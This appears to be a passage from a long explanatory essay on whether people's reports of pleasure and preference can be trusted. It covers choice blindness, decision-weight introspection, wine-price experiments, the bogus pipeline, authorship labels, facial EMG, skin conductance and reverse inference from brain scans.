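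Each correlation rests on only five facts, however, so changing one could alter it greatly. Averaging also hides what individuals knew. Suppose everyone overestimates how much the spilled coffee mattered to them, but the women who minded it most also report the largest effect. The averages will reveal the shared mistake but not the women's knowledge of how they differ from one another.

The observer test can also miss access that people have. In the poster example, an observer who applied the common theory would outscore the woman with imperfect access 80 to 75, even though only she could get any of the conflict cases right. The comparison should therefore include scores on the conflict cases as well as total scores. Equal scores also don't prove that two people used the same method. If a stranger hits a man in the street, the man and every witness can say why he dislikes the stranger, but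 the man may not have worked it out the way they did.

A person's explanation of his reaction can be more accurate than an observer's without coming from introspection. Nisbett and Wilson note that a person may know from experience that he loathes being slapped on the back, and so explain his irritation better than an observer could. He would be drawing on private knowledge of his past rather than on access to the present reaction. The comparison therefore depends on how much the observers know.

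### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University secretly changed what people were explaining, so that the explanations had to be false.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six pairs, they also asked for reasons. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and they looked at it while explaining why they had chosen it.

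Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. In 354 swapped trials, participants noticed the swap at once only 46 times (13%). Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps at once. The overall total was at most 26% after adding those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

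Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces. Some participants praised features that only the swapped-in face had, so their explanations were confabulations, sincere but invented. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the swapped-in face was solemn. They had kept some memory of their original choice even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

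In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected more explanations from 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared word use in 391 explanations and again found few differences between swapped and unswapped trials. They encouraged some people to talk for up to a minute, and those explanations averaged 97 words instead of 20.

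In later work, the same group found that the swap could also influence people's preferences. When participants saw the pairs again, those who had received the face they had rejected tended to choose it. Their new report could then be accurate, because the swap had changed what they preferred.

#### What the swaps don't show

The experimenter swapped the photographs after people had chosen, so their failure to notice the swap doesn't show whether liking produced the original choice. A participant may have felt a clear preference for one face, pointed to it for that reason, and then, through a failure of memory or attention, not noticed that he was holding the other photograph. He could still have reported his preference perfectly.

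The researchers suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm, because people's explanations sound alike whether or not the photographs were swapped. But true and invented explanations can be equally detailed, so the similarity doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody tricks them. A person who is handed a photograph and asked why he chose it will naturally look at it and describe what he finds attractive. This shortcut usually works, because photographs don't normally change between the choice and the question.

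Many participants may also have found the two faces about equally attractive. The researchers found that swaps were no easier to notice when the faces looked less alike, but this doesn't rule that out, because two very different faces can be equally attractive. Someone who barely preferred one face has less reason to object to getting the other. A man who loves the harbour poster and hates the squares would be much harder to fool.

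People can sincerely explain a choice they never made, and neither they nor a listener can reliably tell from the explanation that they didn't make it. A researcher therefore shouldn't take a fluent, confident explanation as a sign that the person knows the real reason for their choice.

### Testing people's knowledge of how they chose

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They had people make many choices, estimated from those choices how much each feature had mattered, and compared the estimates with how much people said it had mattered. Their five main studies included 723 people who made choices and 421 observers.

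In two of the studies, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent, and in a third they chose between real films. A table described each pair of options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. At the end, the film group watched the trailer for one of the films they had chosen, so their choices had a small real consequence. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to describe it.

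#### How choices reveal weights

As with the apple and the crisps, a person's choice can depend on her *weights*, or how much each attribute counts for her. We can learn little about them from one choice, but with 100 choices a computer can search for the weights that best fit them.

People don't always add up weighted attributes. Some go by a single attribute. Others count several attributes equally, or consider only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts too, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have judged some accurate self-reports to be inaccurate because they compared them with the wrong model.

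After the choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and said which shortcuts they had used. For each person, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
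| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported their whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Excluding these people lowered the average correlations only slightly. The correlations also stayed fairly high when the researchers considered only the attributes that mattered most to each person, so the accuracy didn't come only from people knowing which attributes they had ignored. People were much less accurate about the method they had used to choose, and nearly two thirds of those choosing homes got some part of it wrong.

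These weight correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. The scientists' prediction that 36% of participants would report their own method accurately was close to correct.

#### The comparison with observers

People could still report accurate weights by relying on a common theory, since most people would guess that size matters in a home. They could also have remembered their choices and inferred the weights from them. To test these explanations, Morris and colleagues matched observers with people from the first home study and the film study. Each observer saw all of one person's choices, reported that person's weights and method, and earned more money for greater accuracy. The people who made the choices had no such incentive.

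The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. Choosers were also more likely to report the whole method correctly.

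This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because the observers saw the actual choices instead of a brief description, and the researchers measured accuracy person by person. The result suggests that people used something the observers lacked. But an observer could reach 0.63 for homes without any access to the chooser's mind, so only the difference between that and the choosers' 0.80 is evidence of introspection.

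Private knowledge, rather than introspection, might explain that gap. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a large weight on size without examining how she had just chosen. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. These checks help, but a person can have strong opinions about small homes without having rented many, and people of the same age and sex can disagree about kitchens. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this explanation out.

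One proposed test uses a subtle visual cue to change how people choose, in a way that nobody would predict, then checks whether they can report the change. This would deliberately create conflict cases, in which a person who relied on her usual theory about herself would give the wrong answer.

#### How far the results reach

The experiment made introspection fairly easy because the attributes were in a labelled table and people knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. It is easier for someone who decides early on to pick the larger home to report that rule later than to find out why a picture appealed to her. The harbour poster, for example, has no list of attributes to consult. Morris and colleagues agree that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells them out.

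The results from Morris and colleagues are compatible with the stocking study. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the true influences were noticeable and plausible, as size and kitchen quality are. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and the homes, and didn't ask people whether position had influenced them. A person might know precisely how she had weighed space against traffic without knowing that she slightly favoured the home on the right.

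The fitted weights are also estimates rather than a direct record of how people chose. The models keep each person's weights constant throughout and don't allow one attribute to change the importance of another. Morris and colleagues argue that mistakes in the models would mostly add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than measured. That is reasonable for the attributes in the table, but it doesn't apply to influences missing from both the models and the questions.

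Most importantly, the study tested whether people know what drove their choices. It did not test whether they know how much pleasure something gives them, since nobody lived in the homes. The woman in the museum shop could describe perfectly how much weight she gave to colour, subject and size and still misjudge how much she enjoyed the harbour. The results still weaken the general claim that people have no access to how they evaluate things, which removes one reason to distrust their ratings.

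With an AI system, researchers can set the true weights themselves instead of estimating them, which makes for a cleaner test than any experiment with people. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights. The models couldn't guess these weights from common ideas about what matters in a flat, but they could still report them with some accuracy. Further training on reporting made them more accurate, including about choices the researchers hadn't trained them to make. But a model could still have worked out its weights from the choices it would make, as an observer might. The experiment also tested reports of decision weights, not reports of pleasure.

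## Telling a changed report from a changed response

We assumed that the bestseller card in the museum shop changed what the woman said without changing her enjoyment. But a label can also change how much someone enjoys a thing. Suppose the manager hangs a sign beside the harbour photograph saying that it won a national prize, and the woman's rating rises from 7 to 8.5. She may be enjoying the photograph more, or she may be enjoying it as much as before and rating it higher because she doesn't want to seem unable to appreciate a prizewinner.

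If only her answer changed, the 8.5 is a worse measure of her pleasure than the 7 was. If her pleasure changed, the 8.5 is accurate, though the researcher shouldn't expect the photograph to please people as much without the sign.

### Changing when people see the label and who sees the answer

The researcher can show some visitors the sign before they look at the photograph and others after they look, just before they rate it. Both groups then know about the prize when they answer. If the prize affects only what people say, it should raise both groups' ratings equally. If it raises ratings only in the first group, it probably affected those visitors while they were looking.

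*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment of this kind using beer with added vinegar. One group learned about the vinegar before drinking, and another learned after drinking but before rating the beer. The first group gave significantly lower ratings, which suggests that knowing about the vinegar made the beer taste worse. However, people in the second group may have already decided that they liked the beer and been reluctant to change their minds.

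The researcher can also vary who sees the answers. Here are some invented average ratings from four groups of visitors, assigned at random:

- No sign: 7.0
- Sign after looking, anonymous rating: 7.25
- Sign before looking, anonymous rating: 8.0
- Sign before looking, rating said aloud to the researcher: 8.5

The last half point appears only when visitors have an audience, so it is probably a change in what they say. Another quarter of a point appears even when visitors learn of the prize only after looking. The remaining three quarters of a point depends on knowing about the prize while looking, so it is the part most likely to be a change in pleasure.

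Paying people to be accurate is harder, because nobody can check a pleasure rating against the pleasure itself. The researcher could pay visitors for matching the rating they gave before they saw the sign, but this would encourage them to ignore the sign even if it had made them enjoy the photograph more. Promising visitors a poster of whichever photograph they rate highest works better, because overrating the prizewinner could leave them with a poster they like less. Even so, some people would want the prizewinner in order to impress their guests.

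Another common check is a *blind retest*, in which people rate the thing again without the label. This shows whether the label caused the difference, but often can't show whether it changed people's enjoyment or only their reports. Without the sign, the woman's rating should fall back to 7 whether the sign had only made her exaggerate or she had enjoyed the photograph more only while she believed it was a prizewinner.

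| Check | If only the answer changed | If the pleasure changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the label after the experience but before the rating | It has the same effect as revealing it earlier | It has little or no effect |
| Take a rating, reveal the label, then ask again without a second look or taste | The rating moves | The rating stays about the same |
| Make the answers anonymous | The effect shrinks, if people were trying to impress someone | The effect remains |
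| Make a false answer costly | The effect shrinks, if people know their answer is false | The effect remains |
| Remove the label and ask again | The effect disappears | The effect disappears, unless the label taught people something lasting |

### The wine-price experiment

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) reports a well-known experiment on price and pleasure, in which 20 volunteers tasted Cabernet Sauvignon in a brain scanner. The researchers told them there were five wines, costing $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three. One was presented as both the $5 and the $45 wine, another as both the $10 and the $90 wine, and the third only as the $35 wine. According to NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, the volunteers thought the study was about how tasting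 time affects flavour.

They rated both of the repeated wines as more pleasant at the higher price, and across all the tastings price and pleasantness had a correlation of 0.59. They also rated how intense each wine tasted, which the price didn't noticeably affect. About eight weeks later they tasted the wines again without prices, and their ratings no longer differed. (Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*, a press release, claims that they liked the cheapest wine best in this session, which doesn't match the published results.)

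At higher prices, the scans showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that tends to be more active when people report that something is pleasant. This is the main reason people took the experiment as evidence that the volunteers' pleasure had changed. A volunteer who wants to seem discerning can easily add two points to her rating, but it is harder to see how she could raise the activity in her orbitofrontal cortex to match. Baba Shiv, one of the researchers, told Stanford (2008) that price "can actually affect real quality" and that it was changing people's experiences with the product.

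His co-author Antonio Rangel was more careful. He told Caltech that, strictly speaking, the only firm finding was greater activity in an area thought to encode pleasantness. He found it hard to believe that people's experience hadn't changed, but said there was no hard evidence that it had.

Rangel also suggested why a brain might work this way. Its information about a taste is noisy, so it could improve its estimate by including other information, such as the price. Suppose that the taste alone suggests a 5, the price suggests an 8, and the brain gives the taste twice as much weight, for a combined estimate of 6. If the brain combines the two before the drinker feels anything, she feels a 6 and reports it. But she could also feel a 5, think that a $90 wine must be better than that, and report a 6 after doing the same averaging when she picks a number.

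The ratings can't separate these possibilities, because the volunteers always knew the price before they drank. The blind session doesn't help either, since the difference would disappear in both cases. The intensity ratings are more useful, because they show that people didn't rate expensive wines higher on every scale. But someone who wanted to seem discerning would have had no reason to exaggerate intensity. So the case for changed pleasure depends heavily on the scans, and the activity they recorded might reflect a judgment about the wine instead of a feeling.

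### Later wine tastings

Plassmann also worked on a larger follow-up, *How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017), which used three €12 wines and presented each at €3, €6 and €18. On a 9-point scale, the 30 people analysed gave average ratings of 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. In a blind tasting a week later, the average was 5.03. The low price therefore seemed to account for most of the difference, since the average rating was 0.83 below the blind rating at €3 and only 0.18 above it at €18.

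The comparison between scanner and blind-tasting ratings is rough. In the scanner, people sipped 1.25 ml of wine through a tube and rated how pleasant it was, while in the blind tasting they had 5 ml at a time and rated how much they liked it. The published margin of error is also wide enough that the high price could have raised ratings by as much as 0.8. Comparing the two prices avoids these problems because people drank the same wines in the same way at both.

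Schmidt and colleagues also made people pay for some of the sips, at a tenth of the stated bottle price, and this made no difference to the ratings. But people paid the same whatever rating they gave, so the payment gave them no incentive to rate accurately.

Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, moved the experiment to a more natural setting, a public event at the University of Basel. Each of 140 visitors tasted three wines without prices and the same three with prices, some of which were false. These are the average pleasantness ratings for the two wines that sometimes had false prices, on a scale from 1 to 6:

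| | No price | Low price shown | High price shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap wine (really CHF 10) | 2.53 | 2.53 (CHF 10, true) | 3.04 (CHF 40, false) |
| Expensive wine (really CHF 65) | 2.36 | 2.36 (CHF 16, false) | 2.60 (CHF 65, true) |

The false high price raised the cheap wine's rating by half a point, but the false low price didn't significantly lower the expensive wine's rating. The first result was barely significant. The published probability is from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would have given a probability just under 0.05. Werner and colleagues also didn't correct for running several tests.

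People again rated intensity differently from pleasantness. Even without seeing prices, they rated the more expensive wines as more intense, and false prices didn't significantly change this. They could evidently taste some difference between the wines, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't explain why they relied on the price.

Almenberg and Dreber (2011) came closest to a direct test, because they varied both the price and when people learned it. Disclosing a high price before tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Disclosing a low price didn't lower ratings. The timing suggests that the price can change the experience, but an effect found only among women needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

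These experiments also gave conflicting results about which prices affect ratings. In the Basel experiment and in Almenberg and Dreber's, high prices raised ratings and low prices had little effect. Schmidt and colleagues found roughly the reverse, as did Goldstein (2020) in *Half-Blind Tasting*, a pilot study without deception in which a $5 tag had a stronger effect than a $50 tag. It seems fairly safe to conclude that prices can change wine ratings. They plausibly change pleasure too, but very little of the evidence tests that separately.

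Price might still be a useful guide if expensive wine tasted better to people who didn't know what it cost. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings, in which neither the 506 tasters nor the people serving them knew which wines were being poured. The 523 wines cost between $1.65 and $150. For tasters without wine training, a wine that cost ten times as much scored about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. For the 12% with training, it scored about 7 points higher, though that estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

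Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so neither is much help in choosing a bottle. An ordinary drinker who rates expensive wines higher when she sees the prices is therefore probably not getting closer to the ratings she would give in a blind tasting.

### Answers meant for an audience

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A researcher can reduce it with anonymous forms, but people may doubt that the forms are anonymous, or try to look good out of habit. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a more forceful method, the *bogus pipeline*, which convinces people that a machine can detect their true attitude.

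The researcher attaches electrodes to a participant and says that the machine measures tiny muscle reactions. To convince the participant that it works, the researcher uses it to "detect" his views on a few topics. The results are correct because the researcher has secretly seen his answers to an earlier questionnaire. The participant then has to predict what the machine will show about other topics. If he believes it works, he will expect a lie to make him look dishonest or ignorant of himself.

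Sigall and Richard Page used this method with white American students, who rated how well various traits described Black Americans. Students connected to the machine gave more negative descriptions than students who answered without it. In 1993 Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed two decades of such experiments and concluded that the method generally reduces socially desirable answers.

The simplest explanation is that the ordinary answers were partly meant to look good, since a fake machine has no obvious way of making someone more prejudiced. But the answers people give to the machine aren't necessarily accurate. A student who worries that he may harbour prejudices he isn't aware of could play it safe by predicting a worse reading than his feelings justify.

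The method also removes only the errors that people know they are making. If the woman in the museum shop knew she was exaggerating her enjoyment of the prizewinner, the machine might lead her to lower her rating from 8.5 to 7. If she had persuaded herself that she loved it, she would expect the machine to confirm her rating and would have no reason to lower it.

The philosopher Matthew Kieran argues, according to González de Prado's *Dubious Pleasures*, that social considerations often drive people's appreciation of art, especially the desire to appear superior. A snob may sincerely believe he is responding to the music when he is responding mainly to the kind of people who listen to it, and he may even be enjoying himself. Anonymous ratings wouldn't reveal this, because he also wants to seem superior in his own eyes. A researcher would learn more by playing him the same recording under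 the name of an unfashionable orchestra.

### Seeing a picture many times

Even without a label, exposure can change people's preferences. The psychologist James Cutting showed people pairs of Impressionist paintings with similar subjects and techniques, and asked which they liked more. They tended to prefer the painting that had appeared more often in books. Cutting then repeatedly showed students the less familiar paintings during a course, briefly and without comment. By the end, the students no longer favoured the better-known ones.

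The students had no obvious reason to fake a preference for pictures that had flashed up between parts of a lecture, so their response had probably changed. Many people have taken this as evidence of bias, since having seen a painting more often isn't a reason to think it good. But as Irvin points out, the students may have had more opportunity to notice what was valuable in the paintings, in which case exposure made them better judges.

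Kieran, Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan and Margaret Moore tested this with art that they considered bad. They repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a best-selling American painter of glowing cottages. The more the students saw the Kinkades, the less they liked them. Their liking for the comparison paintings, by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais, didn't fall in the same way.

Repeated viewing didn't make people like the Kinkades more, so repetition doesn't simply make people like whatever they see. The result fits the idea that people notice more each time, including the faults. But people may also tire faster of sugary pictures, as they do of very sweet food, without discovering anything wrong with them. One painter is also a narrow basis for a conclusion about bad art. Still, the result shows that a researcher can't call a rating biased just because it changed with exposure.

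### Labels that name a person or an AI

In 2025 Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested whether readers judge the same text differently if they think an AI wrote it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write its own versions. Their 556 participants compared Queneau's passages with GPT-4's. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

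Preferences shifted by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage had the human label, enough to turn an even split into roughly 64 to 36. The effect size was 0.28 (95% range 0.21 to 0.34) on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

The words stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the shift, but it is unclear what the labels changed. A reader may have enjoyed a joke less because she thought nobody had meant it. She may have read less carefully after seeing "AI" and missed the joke. Or she may have enjoyed both passages equally but felt she ought to side with the human. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models, whose preferences shifted by 34.3 points in the same direction. The models may have picked up a common belief that people write better than AI, and that belief could also have influenced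 the human participants' answers, whatever they felt as they read.

Revealing the author only after people had finished reading would test whether the label changes their enjoyment or how they report it. If the gap stayed at 13.7 points, most of it would probably come from how people decide on an answer. If it nearly vanished, the label would have to be present during reading to have most of its effect, and changed enjoyment would be much more likely.

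### Whether pleasure caused by a label is a mistake

Suppose the researcher has done all of this with wine and concludes that a woman really enjoys a $10 bottle more when it has a $90 tag. Her rating is accurate, since she reports the pleasure she feels. If she has made a mistake, it must be in the pleasure itself.

Irvin suggests that this could happen if an irrelevant influence makes people misperceive the thing in front of them, as when shoppers thought identical stockings differed in their weave. If the price tag makes the woman think the wine has a depth it lacks, she is enjoying something that isn't there. González de Prado calls pleasure in art *fitting* when the work deserves it. If the same applies to wine, pleasure far greater than the wine deserves would be unfitting, though she would still feel it.

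But she may be enjoying more than the taste. People enjoy drinking a rare bottle, or one that a friend has saved for ten years, and it would be odd to tell them that only the taste should count. Likewise, someone who receives a letter of condolence reasonably cares whether a person wrote it. If the price or the author is part of what someone enjoys, she is responding to a different object that includes the wine or the text, so she isn't misjudging either one.

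On this view, a false label still misleads her, because the $90 wine she enjoys doesn't exist. Plato argued in the *Philebus* that a pleasure that depends on a false belief can be false in this way, even though the person is really pleased. But a participant who is deceived about a label isn't necessarily biased. If a reader values a poem partly because a person meant it, she *should* enjoy it less when a researcher tells her that an AI wrote it. Swapping the labels shows that she cares about authorship, but it doesn't show whether she is wrong to care.

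The researcher could ask her what she is enjoying. If she says the $90 wine has softer tannins than the $10 one, she is wrong, since they are the same wine. If she says she loves drinking something so special, she is wrong only about the price. Her answer is weak evidence, though, because people often invent explanations for their preferences.

González de Prado describes a mother at a school exhibition who thinks her son's artwork is by far the best there, but knows that she is usually biased about him. González de Prado argues that she should become less confident that the work is excellent, but needn't enjoy it any less. She can reconsider a belief by reasoning about how reliable she is, but people don't generally form or revise their pleasures by reasoning. Her enjoyment may also be fitting, since the work could be excellent despite her bias. Similarly, if a researcher tells the wine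 drinker about the effects of price tags, she has a reason to lower her rating of how good the wine is, but she may have no reason to change her rating of how much she is enjoying it.

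## Adding physiological signals

So far, the researcher has relied mostly on what people say and choose. He could also record a *physiological signal*, a measurement of the body or brain, while they look at the posters. Such signals are harder to fake than ratings, but muscles, sweat glands and brain regions react to many things besides pleasure.

### Facial muscles

Facial electromyography (facial EMG) uses electrodes on the face to detect the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when they contract, even when the contractions are too slight to see. Researchers usually record the corrugator, which pulls the eyebrows down into a frown, and the zygomaticus, which lifts the corners of the mouth into a smile. Together, recordings from these muscles might show whether a response is positive or negative.

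Sato, Minemoto and colleagues (2020), in *Facial EMG Correlates of Subjective Hedonic Responses During Food Consumption*, tested this with 24 volunteers and 18 bite-sized pieces of sweet jelly. The jellies came in three textures and six flavours, including vanilla and a cheesy-smelling acid. The volunteers chewed each piece for five seconds, then held it still in their mouths for another five so that chewing wouldn't disturb the recording. They then rated their liking, their wanting, and how positive and how aroused they felt. The researchers recorded activity in the frowning and smiling muscles and two chewing muscles, along with heart rate and a voltage on the palm that changes with sweating.

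People's tastes varied a lot. One man, for example, gave the least popular jelly his second-highest score. The researchers therefore compared each person's ratings only with that person's own signals. When people reported more liking, more wanting or a more positive feeling, their frowning muscle was less active. None of the other signals, including activity in the smiling muscle, was reliably related to any of the ratings.

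Even for the frowning muscle, the average correlations were no stronger than about 0.30. At that strength, muscle activity accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings, and using it to guess someone's ratings would reduce the typical error by only about 5%.

Liking and wanting ratings were strongly correlated (0.81 on average). When the researchers held the other ratings constant, only liking was still associated with less frowning. Sato and colleagues take this as support for the distinction between liking and wanting. Their interpretation fits the research on rats' faces, but the liking question always came first on the screen, so people may have answered it most accurately. If all the questions measured one feeling, the rating with the least random error would be the most likely to stay correlated with activity in the frowning muscle.

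With advertisements, activity in the smiling muscle tracked reported pleasure more closely than activity in the frowning muscle did. Lajante, Droulers and colleagues (2020), in *Looking at Aesthetic Emotions in Advertising Research Through a Psychophysiological Perspective*, showed three commercials to 51 young adults and analysed the data from 46. People whose smiling muscle was more active reported more pleasure. More frowning-muscle activity went with less pleasure, but this link was weaker and barely significant. Together, activity in the two muscles explained 13% of the variation in reported pleasure.

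The difference may arise because holding jelly still in the mouth gets in the way of smiling, while cheerful commercials give people little reason to frown. But researchers should choose in advance which muscle to record. If they wait to see which one agrees with the ratings and then explain why it was the right choice, they will find support for the method too easily.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

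Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so a researcher can measure tiny changes in sweating by passing a weak current between two fingers. Sweat glands in the fingers respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Heart rate depends on that system and on the parasympathetic system, which slows the heart. Researchers use both measures as signs of *arousal*, meaning how stirred up a person is.

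Salimpoor, Benovoy and colleagues (2009), in *The Rewarding Aspects of Music Listening*, recruited people who reliably got pleasurable chills from particular pieces. Twenty-six of them listened to music they had chosen themselves, holding down buttons to show whether they felt no, low or high pleasure and pressing another whenever they had a chill. The researchers also played each piece to someone who found it neutral, to check whether its tempo or volume affected listeners' bodies regardless of enjoyment.

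Among those who loved the music, arousal rose with reported pleasure. Their hearts beat about 5 or 6 beats a minute faster during moments of low pleasure than during neutral moments, and about 8 beats faster during chills. Skin conductance also peaked during chills. Listeners who found the same pieces neutral showed no significant changes at the same moments, so the sound alone doesn't explain the pattern. (The statistical tests treated about 1,400 three-second stretches of music as separate observations, although they came from only 26 people, so the results look more certain than they are.)

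Salimpoor and colleagues point out that arousal doesn't imply pleasure, because fear and anxiety are also states of high arousal. They deliberately left out music that listeners found unpleasant, so their results don't show that skin conductance measures musical pleasure.

Merrill, Ackermann and Czepiel (2023), in *Effects of disliked music on psychophysiology*, adapted the design to music that people hated. They surveyed 529 people to find some who disliked particular pieces because the music made them feel stressed or otherwise unpleasant, rather than because it bored them. Forty-one people then listened to three pieces they hated and three that other participants hated but they themselves found neutral. The results of the two studies overlap a good deal:

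| | As pleasure in loved music rose (Salimpoor and colleagues) | Disliked music compared with neutral music (Merrill and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Rose | Rose |
| Heart rate | Rose | Rose |
| Breathing rate | Rose | No significant difference |
| Temperature | Fell | Rose |
| Frowning muscle | Not recorded | Rose |
| Smiling muscle | Not recorded | Rose |

A researcher can't tell from a faster heartbeat and damp palms alone whether a listener was hearing her favourite piece or one she couldn't stand. Temperature did move in opposite directions for the two kinds of music, but using it to tell pleasure from displeasure would be risky. The studies tested different people in different ways, and Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work in which fearful music lowered body temperature, as pleasurable music did in the 2009 study.

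Activity in the smiling muscle is also hard to interpret. When people listened to neutral pieces, it was most active during pleasant moments, but when they listened to pieces they hated, it was most active during very unpleasant ones. They were probably grimacing, which uses some of the same muscles as smiling. The frowning muscle was more consistent. For both neutral and hated pieces, it was active during very unpleasant moments and quiet during pleasant ones.

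#### Adding and subtracting pleasure and displeasure

Most questionnaires put pleasure and displeasure at opposite ends of one scale. Kron, Pilkiw and colleagues, in *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience?* (2015), asked about them separately, which helps explain why skin conductance behaves as it does. Their earlier work had suggested two simple approximations:

arousal ≈ pleasure + displeasure

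valence ≈ pleasure − displeasure

Suppose the picture of the harbour gives the woman in the museum shop 6 units of pleasure and no displeasure, and the picture of squares gives her 6 units of displeasure and no pleasure. A photograph of her childhood street gives her 3 units of each. All three pictures have an arousal of 6, so they should make her sweat about equally, even though their valences are +6, −6 and 0.

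In the 2015 study, 30 students rated 72 pictures while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. The students' arousal ratings didn't improve predictions of the skin response beyond what their pleasure and displeasure ratings already provided. This suggests that the skin response reflects the combined strength of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Activity in the frowning muscle does vary with valence, so a researcher could record it with skin conductance to estimate both the strength and direction of the feelings.

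Skin conductance can also miss pleasure. Lajante and colleagues recorded it during the commercials and found that it predicted neither reported pleasure nor attitudes towards the ads. Commercials seldom arouse people much, and these viewers reported an average arousal of only 1.8 out of 5. Salimpoor and colleagues write that arousal accompanies pleasurable states, but their evidence comes from people selected for getting chills. The woman in the museum shop is more like someone watching a pleasant commercial, so she could be enjoying the harbour even if her palms stay dry.

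### Brain imaging

When part of the brain becomes more active, it receives extra oxygen-rich blood, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change a few seconds later. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI but shows less precisely where in the brain the signals come from.

Researchers who study pleasure with fMRI often look at the nucleus accumbens, the reward-related structure from the rat experiments, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which was more active when people drank wine with a high price tag. Both respond to things people enjoy, but they may also respond to things people want. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a review of brain imaging in marketing, describes a study in which the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens, was involved in *anticipating* money and social rewards, while receiving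 them involved other regions.

Another kind of scan, positron emission tomography (PET), uses a radioactive tracer to estimate how much dopamine the brain releases. *Music-Evoked Emotions*, a review, describes a PET study that linked musical chills to dopamine release. The rat evidence ties dopamine to wanting, so chills could involve an intense desire for the next few notes. But Merrill and colleagues mention a study in which people given a drug that the body turns into dopamine reported more pleasure from music. Either dopamine works differently when people listen to music, or people don't separate liking from wanting when they report pleasure.

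#### Inferring a feeling from brain activity

Suppose a scan shows activity in the woman's nucleus accumbens, and the researcher concludes that she is enjoying the harbour. He is making a *reverse inference*, reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental state thought to have caused it. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gave the best-known analysis of when this works. The inference is weak if other states activate the region just as often as pleasure does, even if pleasure usually activates it.

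Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what else the researcher needs to know:

P(pleasure | activity) = P(activity | pleasure) × P(pleasure) ÷ P(activity)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases where people feel pleasure and in 30% of cases where they don't. If the researcher thought before the scan that the woman had a 50% chance of feeling pleasure, the calculation is:

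- Pleasure and activity: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- No pleasure but activity anyway: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15
- Probability of pleasure given activity: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15) = 73%

Now suppose she has said that the harbour gives her no pleasure, and he believes her enough to put the initial probability that it does at 10%. The same scan raises that probability only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. If the region were active in only 5% of cases without pleasure, the scan would raise it to 64%.

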